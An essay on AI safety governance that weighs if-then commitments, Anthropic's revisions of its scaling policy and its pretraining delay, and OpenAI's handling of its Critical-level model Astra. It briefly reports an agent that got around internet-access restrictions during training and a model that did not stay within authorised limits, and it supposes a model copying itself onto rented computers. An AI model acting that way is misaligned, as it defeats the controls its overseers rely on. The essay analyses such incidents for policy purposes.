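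| Strict limits | 200 | 300 |

If people will accept a cost of at most 100 when AI is safe and at most 400 when it is dangerous, neither measure is robust. They then have to judge how likely the danger is. Strict limits have the lower expected cost if 200 + 100*p* < 10 + 800*p*, where *p* is the probability that AI is dangerous. This holds when *p* is above about 27%. So robust measures let people avoid the dispute over forecasts only when there is a measure whose cost is acceptable whether AI turns out to be safe or dangerous.

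Some pessimists think no moderate measure is strong enough. Writing for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) says in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. He does not believe anyone is a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe. A sceptic would not agree to years of delay based on that forecast, but might agree to a delay that starts only if a specific danger appears.

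### A promise with a trigger

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, set out the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in September 2024. His main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. As Carpenter and colleagues summarise his reasoning, very few people both know how to make such a weapon and want to use one. An AI model that could advise people on making one as well as a human expert could would remove this protection.

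A commitment based on the example needs four parts. The *capability* is giving a novice the kind of help an expert in biological weapons could give. The *test* might be a laboratory trial like the one in 2025 that compared novices with and without AI. The *threshold* might be that AI doubles the novices' success rate on harmless tasks that require similar skills. The *promised response* is that the company will not release the model until its safeguards reliably stop users from getting this help and its security can prevent thieves from copying the model. If the company can't meet both conditions, it stops developing more capable models until it can.

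Someone who expects a dangerous AI capability next year and someone who expects it never can both support a promise to act if it appears, because the sceptic thinks they will never have to act on it. They need to agree only on what would count as dangerous and how to respond. This is a big advantage over a law that imposes burdens immediately.

The test may not give a clear answer, though. The results of the 2025 trial were compatible with anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling of success, so the trial could not have shown whether a model had crossed this threshold. A commitment therefore also has to specify what the company will do if the result is inconclusive. Requiring a response unless the company can rule the capability out will often lead to safeguards it doesn't need, while requiring one only after proof may bring them too late.

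In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards that its policy called AI Safety Level 3, as a precaution after testers found that the model might help novices make biological weapons. This part of the policy worked roughly as intended. But Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that in 2023 the company had also promised to define Level 4 by the time it reached Level 3, including the tests that would warn that a model was approaching it. Anthropic changed that promise in October 2024, and when it released Opus 4 it had published general thresholds for Level 4 but not the detailed warning tests.

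### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

The most important promise in Anthropic's original policy was to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the company would stop developing and deploying models that were about to reach a new level if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version that dropped this commitment.

Anthropic said that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It added that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that the company had hoped for. Mengesha and colleagues interpret the new policy to mean that Anthropic would slow down only if rivals took measures it could verify.

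This is a reasonable argument against pausing alone, but it was just as reasonable in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. The company's expectation that others would follow had changed. The promise depended on a forecast of what competitors and governments would do, even though if-then commitments are supposed to work without a forecast of when AI capabilities will arrive.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the pause with other requirements. The company must publish a plan for improving its safety work and regular reports on the risks of its models, with provision for outside reviewers. This gives the public more information but leaves the company to decide what to do. Zvi Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for admitting the change openly instead of quietly breaking its word. But in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he complains that the company will now simply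 make arguments that seem reasonable to itself and decide that the benefits exceed the risks.

By 8 July, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times. Frequent revision is sensible when the technology changes this fast, because a rule written in 2023 could easily have become a bad one by 2026. But outsiders get little assurance from a promise that the company can rewrite at any time.

### OpenAI reaches its Critical level

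OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, ranks dangerous capabilities as High or Critical. In cybersecurity, Critical includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI committed to halting further development of a Critical model until it had specified what safeguards would be adequate for that level. It also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

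On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the Critical level. *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra* (2026), says that the company also suspended for two weeks that month the part of its training that prepares models for release, and delayed its largest planned training run of this type until 28 August. On 1 September OpenAI declared Astra its first Critical model, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI limited the full abilities to a small group of testers.

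OpenAI did part of what it had promised. It treated an uncertain result as a warning, stopped some of its work and added safeguards before release. But it did not halt all development, and it restarted the large training run four days before it declared the model Critical. It had promised to halt until adequate safeguards existed, so whether it kept the promise depends on whether the new safeguards were adequate. OpenAI itself judged both that and when the model had crossed the threshold. Axios had reported in August, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), that the company was also going to change the rules.

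OpenAI's next pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around a restriction on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

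News broke on 28 September that OpenAI had withheld a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company halted the rollout after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Giving up a planned release is expensive, so this decision is better evidence that OpenAI takes the danger seriously than any published policy.

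No capability threshold required either of these September decisions. OpenAI acted because of what its models *did* when they had the opportunity, whereas Karnofsky's example and the Critical level are about what a model *can* do. A model that stays within its instructions is much safer than an equally capable one that doesn't, but a commitment that covers only capabilities would apply to both in the same way. Companies and governments would therefore also need thresholds for how often a model exceeds its instructions.

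### Anthropic delays its next model

Anthropic announced a pause nine months after it dropped the promise to pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) repeats his view that stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues that the industry has to slow down. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he explains that the company had decided to require better alignment and security than it then had. It therefore moved its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. He writes that no incident prompted the delay.

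Mathur reports that the company is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that it has paused the general release of new frontier models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on later ones. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement. It does not apply to safety research, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research.

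None of this fulfilled an if-then commitment, because Anthropic had not said in advance which capability would cause a delay or how good its security had to be before training could start. It set a new standard and found that it did not yet meet it. Anthropic will also decide when it has met that standard. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the delay will continue beyond January if the company is not satisfied with its progress by then.

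Outsiders can't easily check that the delay is real. A reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent these weeks on the later stages of training anyway. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company had seen the original November date. But it accepts that something was postponed, because Anthropic had already mentioned the delay in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk. Independent evaluators may soon provide a better check. They have begun working with Anthropic, with access similar to its employees', and could confirm when training was due to start and when it actually started.

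The company describes the same decision differently in its prospectus, which, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, lists the delay among the risks to investors and warns that such pauses could postpone revenue and leave Anthropic behind its competitors. Investors did not seem alarmed when Amodei announced the delay again. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, although Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy them that afternoon.

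After reviewing Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay loses about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have in 2025.

### What competition does to a promise

Amodei compares the delay with the gaps between competitors. He writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is nearly a quarter of a six-month lead, so a company that intends to stay ahead can accept a few such delays, but nothing close to the many years that Lifland thinks necessary.

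Another reader of StanislavKrym's post used numbers to argue against stopping alone. Suppose Anthropic thinks there is an 80% chance of a good outcome if it develops advanced AI first, and a 60% chance if a rival does. If it stops and the rival doesn't, the chance falls by 20 percentage points, so stopping alone is a bad choice. The reasoning is valid, but every company can use it. If each believes it is the most careful, none will stop, even if they all think that slowing down together would raise the chance to 90%.

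Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also doubts that a careful company has to lead the field. Amodei's strategy is a "race to the top", in which Anthropic's good practices attract staff and customers, which pushes rivals to copy them. Amodei admits that this works to some extent from second place, and that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz concludes that the race for better practices is a poor excuse for the race to build more powerful AI, especially since he considers even Anthropic's practices inadequate.

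Competition made the companies unwilling to promise in advance that they would pause, though it did not stop them from pausing in 2026. Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause in February, then delayed a training run in the autumn, when it could choose the length of the delay itself. As thezvi reads Anthropic's October prospectus, the company will admit outside evaluators but will otherwise slow down only if the industry does. A voluntary delay still improves safety if the company uses the time well, but it cannot reassure a rival that would slow down only if it could count on others doing the same.

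A law could give that reassurance, at least within one country. One principle Amodei proposes for American legislation is "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security have improved to match. This is an if-then commitment that a company could not withdraw. Regulators, rather than developers with a financial interest in the decision, would judge whether a model's risks were unacceptable and could block it if they were. Regulators could still misjudge the risks, and pressure to keep up with China might make them reluctant to block a model.

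Lifland and Amodei disagree most about China. Amodei would restrict exports of advanced chips to preserve the American lead, and use some of that lead to move more carefully while seeking cooperation on safety. Lifland would pause American AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume research only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as the competition allowed. His plan depends on a forecast of how the Chinese government would respond, and people agree on that no more than they agree on how AI will develop.

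Even a binding law needs someone who can carry it out. Mengesha and colleagues note that developers' published thresholds differ substantially and that nobody has a reliable way to confirm whether a model has crossed one. If a model copied itself onto rented computers, a government would need to know which agency would detect it, who would take charge and what legal power could make the computers' owner switch them off. All but one of the 13 measures in their trial would generally need preparation before the emergency, so a government that began preparing only after the trigger would have few of them ready.
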